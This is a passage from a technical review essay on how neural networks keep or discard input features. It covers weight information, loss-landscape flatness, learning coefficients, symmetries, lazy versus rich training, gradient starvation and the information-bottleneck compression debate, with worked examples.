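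P and Q only define a code, and different choices give different amounts of information for the same network. Achille and colleagues compare this to choosing a unit of measurement. They also point out that the literal message is very long for typical networks. Sending the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels directly takes about 166,000 bits, while even small networks for that task can have several hundred thousand weights. They therefore study how the information changes with β rather than its absolute value.

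Random labels provide a simple test of this measure. Memorizing one random label out of ten lowers the loss by ln 10 nats and requires at least ln 10 nats in the weights, so memorization should lower the total objective when β is below 1 but not when it is above 1. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, trained an image classifier on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 and found a sharp transition at about the predicted value of β. With real labels, the information needed to fit the data levelled off as they added examples. These results support the measure as an account of what the weights store about the training set, but they do not test which features the activations keep.

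### From few bits in the weights to few bits in the activations

Achille and Soatto argue that limiting the information in the weights makes the activations discard irrelevant properties of new inputs. Their premise is that training limits this information. A penalty on the weights or noise added to them can do this explicitly. They claim that stochastic gradient descent also does it implicitly, because it tends to find flat minima.

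How information in the weights relates to error on new data depends on how one measures it. Achille and colleagues note that Shannon information bounds this error, but it requires averaging over possible training sets, so nobody can compute it from just one. Fisher information, which measures curvature, is computable but does not directly bound the error. Achille and colleagues relate the two measures for stochastic training, to a first-order approximation. The link to generalization also requires that a small change in the data moves the final weights only a little.

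The next premise is that if the weights store few bits, the activations carry few bits about the input. Both papers present bounds to this effect. The 2019 bound concerns effective information, which is the information about the input that would remain in the activations if the weights contained as much noise as they can tolerate.

A rough calculation shows why noise in the weights has this effect. Suppose a hidden unit sums 100 independent inputs, each with variance 1 and weight 0.1, so the unit has variance 1. If each weight tolerates noise with standard deviation 0.01, the unit's noise has a variance of about 0.01, and by the Gaussian formula from the previous section, the noisy unit carries 3.3 bits about its noiseless value. If each weight has a hundredth of the curvature and tolerates noise with ten times the standard deviation, the unit carries only 0.5 bits.

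However, the trained network doesn't contain this noise. Suppose its hidden units are h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output depends only on h₁. The loss has zero curvature along the weight from x₂ to h₂, and no amount of noise in that weight changes the loss, so h₂ has no effective information about x₂. But in the trained network h₂ equals x₂, so a probe can recover x₂ perfectly. A bound on effective information is therefore closer to a statement about what later layers use, and it doesn't limit what a probe can decode.

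The argument also requires the representation to be sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information the input has about the target. For a sufficient representation Z, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(Z;B) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

for any nuisance B, which is something that affects the input but is statistically independent of the target. In the earlier example with a binary shape and a binary background, a representation that copies both has 2 bits about the input. The target accounts for 1 bit, so the representation can contain at most 1 bit about the background. If it has only 1 bit about the input, it can contain none. They also prove that some nuisance nearly reaches the limit, and reaches it exactly if the input determines the target. A sufficient representation is therefore as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it has as few bits about the input as possible.

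The inequality can fail without sufficiency. A representation of only the background has 1 bit of information about the input, so the right-hand side is zero, but the representation also has 1 bit about the background. The definition of a nuisance also excludes many irrelevant features in real data. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the background is informative about the label, and the theorem gives no reason to discard it.

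The relation between minimality and nuisances is the most secure of these steps because it follows from the definitions. The step from weights to activations is weak support for a claim about what a layer keeps, because it replaces the network's actual activations with noisy ones.

### Counting solutions through the gradients of the output

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) connects flatness to discarded information without adding noise. If a network with N weights and one output fits k training examples exactly, its solution set is all the weight settings that fit them. Each example imposes one condition on the weights, so the set usually has dimension N − k, meaning the weights can move within it in N − k independent directions. It can have more dimensions if the conditions overlap.

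To measure the overlap, let gᵢ be the gradient of the output on training input i with respect to the weights, and let these gradients be the columns of a matrix G. The rank of G is the number of linearly independent gradients. To first order, a move in weight space leaves every training output unchanged only if it is perpendicular to all of them, so

dimension of the solution set ≤ N − rank(G)

With squared error, the Hessian at an exact fit is 2GGᵀ. It therefore has as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are independent gradients.

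Hebbar argues that gradients usually become dependent because the network has discarded the information that distinguishes some training inputs from each other. If two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, their gradients are identical for every later weight. The gradients can differ only for earlier weights, and a ReLU that outputs zero may remove those differences too.

A network with three weights shows the effect. Let its output be a·ReLU(wx) + b, and train it on the inputs 1 and 2, both with target 0. Two of its solutions are

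| Weights (w, a, b) | Hidden activations | Gradients | Rank of G | Dimension of solution set | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, 0) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 14 |

The network with w = −1 is flatter, and its hidden layer gives the same activations for the different inputs. With w = 1, the hidden activations differ between inputs, but this difference doesn't affect the network's output.

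The converse is false, because gradients can be linearly dependent even when the hidden activations differ. Suppose a network outputs awx, with a = w = 1, and the inputs 1 and 2 have targets 1 and 2. The hidden activations are 1 and 2, but the gradients of the output with respect to (a, w) are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the rank is 1. The gradients are dependent because this network can only compute multiples of x, so fitting one example also fits the other.

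In the comments on the post, carboniferous_umbraculum similarly argued that a low rank need not indicate lost information, and warned that the claim could become circular if "information loss" were just another name for dependent gradients. The commenter added that the result about dimensions is a standard theorem about smooth functions and that the formula for the Hessian depends on the choice of loss. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objected to counting only perfectly flat directions, because if weights start within a limited range, the volume of good solutions also depends on how steep the other directions are.

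Hebbar reported weak evidence from very small networks, with about 20 weights and 4 training examples. The dimension of the solution set did not predict well which solution training would find. In further experiments, networks with more spare weights were less likely to end at solutions with extra flat directions. Hebbar later gave up the exact claim for practical networks but thought an approximate form might still hold.

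### Which features the Hessian measures

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, also consider how steep the remaining directions are. For a network with one output f, the Hessian at an exact fit has entries proportional to

Σₓ (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ)

where the θs are the weights and the sum runs over the training inputs. McDougall and colleagues treat each derivative as a feature. In their example, f = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, the features are 1, x and cos x. Each entry of the Hessian measures how strongly two of them overlap on the training data. An eigenvalue is then the squared size of an independent combination of features, and an eigenvalue of zero means that the network has fewer independent features than weights.

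If the training inputs in this example are only −1 and 1, cos x equals 0.54 on both. Raising θ₂ by 1 and lowering θ₀ by 0.54 then leaves both outputs unchanged, so this direction is flat. Cos x is redundant on these inputs, but the network has not discarded it, and cos x would still affect the output at x = 0.

A "feature" here is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight, not a property of the input that a layer keeps. For a weight in the last layer, this derivative is the activation that the weight multiplies. A flat direction among those weights therefore corresponds to a combination of activations that is zero on all training inputs. For example, if two hidden units both equal x, their difference is always zero, which creates a flat direction even though the layer keeps x twice. For weights in earlier layers, the derivative also depends on how strongly later layers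 respond.

Carboniferous_umbraculum objected to this definition too, noting that the example is unusually simple because its output is linear in the weights. Bushnaq replied that the post hinted that this measure of independence was the right one but did not derive it. The mathematics does support the narrower claim that, near an exact fit, flatness measures redundancy in how the weights affect the training outputs. A network can be redundant in this sense whether or not it has discarded any information about its input.

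### When second derivatives are not enough

A loss can rise in a direction where its second derivative is zero. If the output is w² and the target is 0, the squared error is w⁴. The gradient of the output and the Hessian are both zero at w = 0, yet zero is the only solution. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, handles such cases by measuring the volume of all weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume follows

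V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient when one considers only the weights near a particular solution. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly and the solution is more degenerate. The number m, called the multiplicity, is a smaller correction.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁² + w₂⁴, w₁ can be as large as ε^(1/2) and w₂ as large as ε^(1/4). The area is proportional to their product, ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ does not affect it and λ = 1/2.

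| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at zero | Learning coefficient λ | Extra bits when ε falls 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 4 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 and 0 | 3/4 | 3 |
| w₁² | 2 and 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

The Hessian does not distinguish the last two losses, but the learning coefficient does. The multiplicity m matters where solution sets cross. Without a penalty, a feature unrelated to the target contributes ½a²b² to the loss of the two-layer linear network from the earlier section. This term is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin, and it has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

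Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length. They divide the distributions that a model can represent into cells that are hard to tell apart with n examples. A cell that takes up more of the weight space gets a shorter code. They prove that, with a suitable code of this kind, the message for n examples exceeds the shortest possible average length by

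λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

nats, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The proof assumes independent examples drawn from a distribution that the model can represent exactly, along with some technical conditions.

If all d weights have positive curvature, λ = d/2, so each weight needs ½ ln n nats, which matches the calculation at the start of this section. With a million examples, the leading term is about 20 bits for w₁² + w₂² and 15 for w₁² + w₂⁴. The size of a positive curvature affects only the term that stays bounded as n grows. Cutting the allowed loss to a quarter adds one bit to each weight in the first table, whatever its curvature, so the steepest weight needs 6.6 bits more than the flattest however small the allowed loss is.

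### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If a rounding cell has to have no more volume than the region of acceptable loss, then the number of bits per weight is approximately

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. To estimate λ, they moved the weights in a random walk around each checkpoint and measured the average rise in loss. They then found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the loss from increasing by more than 0.5.

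Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more intervals. Linear fits to this relationship had an R² of at least 0.98, but they left out some checkpoints. The formula predicts that λ is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but the reported fits use the number of intervals. Either relationship might look linear over a short range. An allowance of 0.5 is large for a theory about very small ε, although other allowances gave similar curves.

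Training time is another possible explanation. Estimated λ mostly rose during training, and plotting the number of intervals against training steps gave similar curves. A close fit within one model's checkpoints could therefore arise because both quantities increase with time.

Results from other ways of compressing the models matched λ less closely. Models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, but for the largest model this relationship levelled off late in training. Models with a higher λ also tolerated less noise when the researchers added it in proportion to each weight, but the relationship was more complicated when the noise was the same size on every weight. The results of removing attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, were too irregular to compare with λ.

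Urdshals and colleagues list serious problems with the estimates of λ, which depend on the sampling settings and may be systematically wrong. The experiments support a relationship between λ and the precision needed for the weights, but they concern the whole model, so they don't show which features a checkpoint has kept or dropped.

### Flat directions from symmetry

A network may also have flat directions because different sets of weights compute the same function. In a linear network W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged. As in the linear autoencoder, this can change each feature's share of the variance, but a linear probe can still recover the same features, so these flat directions do not indicate any loss of information.

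Kühn and Rosenow (2026) argue in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that symmetries like these account for most of the near-zero eigenvalues in fully connected networks. They began with a linear network that had 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs. Of its 460 weight directions, 400 come from symmetries and have zero curvature. They then gradually changed the activation function from linear to ReLU and measured the Hessian at an exact fit each time.

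Most of the 400 zero eigenvalues rose slowly, in proportion to the square of the change. Twenty stayed at zero because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor still leaves the function unchanged. Such rescaling can also change a network's sharpness. In the full ReLU network, the flattest directions lay almost entirely in the space of the original symmetries, but even a random direction would have had an average overlap of 0.87 with that space. The steepest directions had almost no overlap with it, which is stronger evidence.

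They repeated the comparison on a ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 to 53% test accuracy. Removing the nonlinearities gave a linear network with 409,980 flat or nearly flat directions. Of these, 383,232 came from symmetries and 26,748 from input directions with little variance. All but nine of the ReLU network's 900 steepest directions lay almost entirely outside this flat space.

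Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the 5,000 steepest directions, but these covered about 95% of the 900 dimensions in which the linear network curves, so the remaining directions must be almost entirely flat in the linear network too. The clean separation depended on rescaling the inputs so that 100 directions had equal variance and the rest had very little. Without this step, the effects of symmetry and input variance were hard to tell apart.

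These symmetries do more than mix the hidden units. For a two-layer linear network with N inputs, M hidden units and C outputs, where N > M > C, Kühn and Rosenow count M² invertible mixings and another (N − M)(M − C) flat directions. Along the latter, input directions that the hidden layer had ignored enter the layer in places that the output does not read. The same reasoning divides the 383,232 symmetries of the linear CIFAR-10 network as follows:

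| Change to the weights | Number of directions |
|---|---|
| Invertible mixing within either hidden layer | 32,768 |
| Equal shifts of all output scores, which leave the predicted probabilities unchanged | 128 |
| New input directions sent where the output does not read them | 350,336 |

More than 90% of the symmetries therefore change which input directions the first hidden layer carries without changing the output. Such a flat direction shows that the output does not depend on part of the hidden layer, but that part may contain a lot of information about the input or none. The split is exact only for the linear network, because a ReLU makes these symmetries approximate.

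Symmetry also inflates the number of bits in the weights. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, study bounds on test error that use D[Q ‖ P], the same divergence that Achille and colleagues use for the information in the weights. They call two sets of weights equivalent if they give the same predictions on every input, and split the divergence exactly into

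D[Q ‖ P] = (cost of choosing a function) + (cost of choosing among equivalent weights)

Only the bits used to choose a function affect prediction. Reordering h hidden units, for example, gives up to h! sets of weights that compute the same function. If P gives every ordering the same probability and Q concentrates near one of them, choosing the ordering takes about log₂(h!) bits, or 716 bits for a layer of 128 units. This redundancy doesn't produce flat directions, because the orderings are separate points in weight space.

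Honavar and colleagues show that the information needed to choose a function equals the smallest divergence among all Q with the same distribution over functions. Using this minimum removes the part of the description length that comes only from how one writes the network down. They also note that moving among equivalent weights never changes the loss, but a locally flat direction can still change the function. Their results apply only to weights that give exactly equal predictions. They do not provide a new kind of bound or show that having many equivalent weights improves generalization.

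Equivalence in this sense depends only on the network's output. In the earlier example with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, setting the weight into h₂ to zero removes x₂ from the hidden layer, but the network still computes the same function. Specifying that function takes the same number of bits whether or not the layer keeps x₂.

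## The view that initialization, learning order and architecture decide

Two networks that compute the same function can carry different features in their hidden layers. The fourth view attributes this to initialization, learning order and architecture. One strong argument for it is that changing the starting weights can change the representation even when the data, the architecture and the final function stay the same.

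### Lazy and rich training

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. The unit computes h = ax₁ + cx₂ from two independent inputs of variance 1, and the network's output is

α(bh − x₁ − x₂)

The weights a, b and c all start at 1, so the output starts at zero, and α sets its scale. The target is x₁, so a perfect fit requires α(ab − 1) = 1 and bc = 1, which gives a/c = 1 + 1/α. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches a perfect fit for every α. It also keeps b² − a² − c² constant, which determines the final weights together with the conditions for a perfect fit.

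| Output scale α | Final a, b and c | Share of the hidden unit's variance due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 1.49, 1.34, 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 10.1, 10.0, 0.10 | 0.01% |

All three networks output exactly x₁. At α = 100, tiny changes to the weights are enough, and the hidden unit still carries the useless input almost as strongly as the useful one. Researchers call this the lazy regime. At α = 0.01, the weights must change a lot, and the useless input almost disappears from the hidden unit. This is called the rich or feature-learning regime. Large starting weights act like a large α, because multiplying the weights of both layers by k multiplies the output by k².

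Larger networks follow the same pattern. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling down the output moves networks of ordinary width towards the rich regime, and very small starting weights often produce the stepwise learning seen in linear networks. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared the two regimes in networks with 100 hidden units. The rich network learned a low-dimensional projection of the input and generalized to unseen points. The lazy network kept a high-dimensional representation that depended on its random starting weights and did not generalize to those points.

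Real networks can fall between the regimes, like the middle row of the table. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum that depends on the scale of the starting weights in each layer, and finds that intermediate settings generalize best on some tasks. The balance between layers also matters. In the model in *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), feature learning generally requires larger starting weights in the second layer than in the first.

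### How rich training shrinks uninformative directions

Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, worked out how strongly a network in the rich regime suppresses input coordinates that do not affect the label. In their stripe task, the inputs are random Gaussian points in d dimensions, and the label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. The label is negative if x₁ is between −0.3 and about 1.19, and positive otherwise. The network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units, and an output scale α like the one above sets the regime.

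Early in rich training, the output is still close to zero, so every example has equal weight in the gradient. The update to a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to the average of input times label over the examples that activate the unit. This average has a fixed size along x₁, but along the other coordinates it comes mostly from chance correlations, which are of order 1/√p for p training examples. The weights grow exponentially and align with the update, so the informative weights become larger than the uninformative ones by a factor of order √p.

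Simulations in 5 and 10 dimensions confirmed this scaling, as did a second task in which the label depended on two coordinates out of three. In the lazy regime, the weights kept their original spread over all directions and no such shrinking occurred. For d = 5, the theory predicts that ten times as much data divides the test error by about 4.9 in the rich regime and 2.4 in the lazy regime, and the simulations were consistent with this. When Paccolat and colleagues shrank the uninformative coordinates of the data in advance and then trained in the lazy regime, the error nearly matched that of rich training, so the shrinking accounts for most of the rich regime's advantage.

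The uninformative weights still grow, but more slowly than the informative ones. Activations therefore contract along some directions only relative to others, and a decoder might still recover the suppressed coordinates if there is no noise. Paccolat and colleagues found similar signs of contraction in a 16-layer convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, although nobody knows in advance which directions of such images are uninformative. They also note that, on several image benchmarks, fully connected networks trained with plain gradient descent do not tend to gain from rich training.

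### Several kinds of rich training

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, show that equally successful rich networks can organize their activations differently. They treat the activations for each class as a cloud of points with a radius R, its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and an effective dimension D. Their measure of how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds is the capacity, approximately

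(1 + 1/R²)/D

With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. A network can double it by reducing D to 5 or R to 0.58.

As Chou and colleagues moved the training of two-layer networks from lazy to rich, radius and dimension both fell. When they made training richer still, the dimension kept falling but the radius rose again. They also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, on simulated decision tasks, and varied the rank of the starting weight matrix. The recurrent networks all reached about the same capacity, but those with a low starting rank ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than those with a high starting rank.

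The degree of richness also affected which features a linear probe could recover. Chou and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then fitted probes to the last layer to predict the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose as training became richer, but in the richest setting it dropped sharply, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not. Very rich training can thus make features less accessible if the training labels do not require them.

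Other properties of the representation do not depend on the starting weights in the long run. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts, for instance whether the difference between squares and circles is the same for red objects as for blue ones. In their solvable linear network, the cosine between the two directions ends at

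(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

Here ν is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape, written νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the targets. With νₓ = 0.25 and νᵧ = 0.04, the final cosine is 0.82 for any nonzero starting weights. The scale of these weights affects only the highest cosine reached during training.

This result limits how much initialization can decide, but it depends on an assumption about the loss. The penalty applies only to the output weights, so the hidden activations keep growing until they are much larger than their starting values. In the one-unit example, training stops at a finite fit and the effect of initialization remains. Architecture matters in both cases. Yang and colleagues find that deeper linear networks align the directions better, and that in ReLU networks the alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

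### When two features predict the same label

Simplicity bias is networks' tendency to rely on features that are easy to compute. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested it on images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some data sets, two of these features each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could use either. Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and fitted linear probes to the upper layers.

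Colour always became much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network, even though it predicted every label. Untrained networks showed the same ranking, so the architecture and random weights already favour the feature that will be easier to decode after training.

A network can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half determined an easy linear feature, and the other half determined a hard feature that required an exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two conditions holds). The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label on only 80% of examples and the hard feature matched on 90%. Probes could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network used it,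 and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet a probe could recover single inputs from either half with about 80% accuracy even when the associated feature did not predict the label, so the network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing it.

Gradient starvation explains how an early feature can block a later one. With cross-entropy loss and labels y = ±1, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(yf)), where f is the network's output. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore has almost no pull. Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and on every example x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both inputs predict the label perfectly. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with small steps gives these values at time t = 100:

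| Inputs available | Contribution of x₁ to yf | Contribution of x₂ to yf | Remaining pull per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ only | – | 4.57 | 0.010 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 6.21 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

The second input gains much less weight when the first is present, although it is just as reliable in both cases.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient Starvation* that, in lazy networks with two coupled features and a weight penalty, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped classes. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small margin, made the network ignore the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this.

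Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy for gradient starvation, penalizes the size of the outputs instead of the weights, so a network gains less by using one feature to become very confident. It was tested on photographs of faces in which hair colour correlated with gender and blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. This variant of the penalty had four settings to tune. Because spectral decoupling changes the loss, the result shows that starvation depends on the objective as well as on the order of learning.

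A second experiment used handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 24% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68%. This is weaker evidence for starvation. Label noise limited a classifier based on the digit's shape to 75% accuracy, so colour was the better predictor in training, and even a classifier that had learned both features perfectly should have followed colour when the two disagreed. Pezeshki and colleagues report that the network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned colour but made less confident predictions from it. They also chose the penalty's settings using the test images.

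### Equal function, unequal variance

In these experiments the features compete to predict one label. Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by giving every feature its own output. Their network, described in the first section, predicted both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly, yet the easy one explained far more of the last hidden layer's variance. Learning order may explain the difference, since the network learned the easy feature almost at once. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

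To test this explanation, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. They then counted the variance due to every pattern of the inputs that determine the hard feature, not just the feature's final value. With this broader count, a large gap remained when the network learned both features together. The gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature did.

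A network can build a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute exclusive-or as "at least one but not both" or as "the first only, or the second only", and each way leaves different intermediate results in the activations. In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and this variety of solutions together account for most of the bias.

A feature's frequency and its position in the output also changed how much variance it explained. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. This is partly because a binary feature with frequency q that shifts the activations by a fixed amount contributes variance in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. The same arithmetic does not explain the effect of position. Lampinen and colleagues trained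 transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to report eight features in sequence, with a random order in each of 128 data sets. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the answer, though position had little effect in the part of the network that reads the input.

Some of these biases depend on the architecture and training method. Deeper fully connected networks had larger gaps between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. With moderate dropout and the optimizer Adam, the hard feature ended slightly ahead of the easy one. Residual networks lost their preference for shape in a task with three objects, where they favoured colour and texture. A general rule such as "simple features take more variance" therefore has exceptions, which no theory yet predicts.

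The share of a representation's variance that each feature takes up can influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of already trained networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

### Does early curvature set the learning order?

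Defenders of the curvature view can reply that learning order results from curvature early in training. In two-layer linear networks, for example, the features with the most negative curvature at zero weights grow first. In the networks Paccolat and colleagues studied, the informative weights also outgrow the others while the output is still near zero.

The same reply applies to gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature's strength s as a singular value of the matrix of output gradients at the start of training, with each row multiplied by its example's label. When the outputs are zero, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each output is ¼. The Gauss-Newton curvature along the feature's direction in weight space, summed over examples, is therefore s²/4, so stronger features have higher initial curvature. In the numerical example above, the loss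 curves only along the direction (3, 1) in weight space, and the weights stay on that line.

However, this curvature doesn't depend on the labels. It determines how fast a network can learn along a direction, while the slope of the loss determines whether there is anything to learn there. The output gradients also depend on the architecture and the starting weights, so early curvature partly reflects how those two factors act. Experiments that vary the output scale can't separate the explanations, because the scale also changes the curvature. In the one-unit network, the starting point has a direction of negative curvature only if α is below ½.

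Early curvature cannot account for unequal variance in the same way. If it worked only through learning order, training the hard feature first should have given that feature the larger share of variance, but the easy feature stayed ahead. A linear example shows that two features can have unequal variance even when their learning curves are identical. In this example, two independent features of strength 1 each have their own hidden unit and output, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. For the first feature, a starts at 1.94 and b at 0, and for the second, these values are swapped.

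| | Final a | Final b | Strength ab | Sharpness | Share of hidden variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 | 94% |
| Second feature | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.25 | 6% |

Exchanging a and b leaves the loss unchanged, so the two features have the same loss, the same speed of learning and the same Hessian eigenvalues throughout training. Only the starting weights distinguish them. Rescaling the layers after training could produce the same difference, but here gradient descent produces it without rescaling.

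The eigenvectors do differ, because the steep direction lies mainly in the outgoing weight for the first feature and in the incoming weight for the second. The curvature for the outgoing weight alone is a², which is 4 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second, so it would rank the shares correctly. But as in linear regression, this curvature is the variance of what the weight multiplies, so it doesn't explain why the variances differ.

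## Do trained networks discard information about their inputs?

An ordinary classification loss does not reward a network for discarding information about its input, and researchers have argued since 2017 about whether trained networks do so anyway. Much of the argument is about measurement, because in a network without noise, an estimate of the mutual information between the input and the representation can be finite and change during training only if researchers add an assumption about precision.

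### The two phases

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to sort patterns of 12 binary values into two classes. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could list every possible input. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh activations, which level off at −1 and 1. To get finite values for mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin each activation fell into.

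Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting phase and the compression phase, and suggested that compression largely explains why deep networks generalize. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

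They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient was much smaller than its variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this movement, limited only by the need to keep training error low, produces layers that leave as much uncertainty as possible about the input.

### How bins can create compression

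In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same two phases. But when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, even with a different estimation method.

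A single unit is enough to show how this can happen. Its input is −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, so it contains 3 bits. The unit multiplies the input by a weight w and applies tanh or ReLU, and the bins are 0.25 wide.

| Weight w | tanh, binned estimate | tanh, actual bits | ReLU, binned estimate | ReLU, actual bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.81 | 3 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 3 | 1.55 | 2 |
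| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

As the weight grows, the estimate for the tanh unit rises and then falls, as in the two phases. At w = 1.5, the activations for the four positive inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, so they share a bin. The four values still differ, so a decoder could recover each input exactly by inverting tanh and dividing by w. The ReLU unit does discard information, because it maps all four negative inputs to zero, but its estimate only rises.

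Saxe and colleagues derived the same pattern for a Gaussian input. They also found that the activations of their tanh networks moved into the flat parts of the curve during training. This fits the 2017 experiments, in which the weights grew considerably.

To test the role of randomness, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the whole data set at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. In networks that did not compress, the average gradients still went from large to small relative to their variation. Saxe and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that random movement of the weights produces variety across training runs, while the information in a layer depends on how a single trained network represents different inputs. Greater variety across runs therefore doesn't imply that any one network distinguishes fewer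 inputs.

Compression also did not reliably accompany generalization. Linear networks generalized well in one setting and badly in another, without compressing in either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but also overfitted, meaning that fitting the training set hurt their accuracy on new data. The linear results do not depend on bins, because Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information exactly by assuming, only for the analysis, a fixed amount of Gaussian noise in the hidden layer.

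They also trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the total information about the input showed no such fall. A network can therefore suppress irrelevant features without a drop in the total. Because the calculation includes the assumed noise, the fall shows that the hidden layer responded less to the irrelevant inputs. A decoder reading the layer without that noise might still have recovered them.

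### Adaptive bins

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the ReLU results also depended on the bins. Saxe and colleagues had used one range for the whole network, set by the largest activation during training. But the largest activation in a layer could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so in some layers almost all activations fell into the lowest bin.

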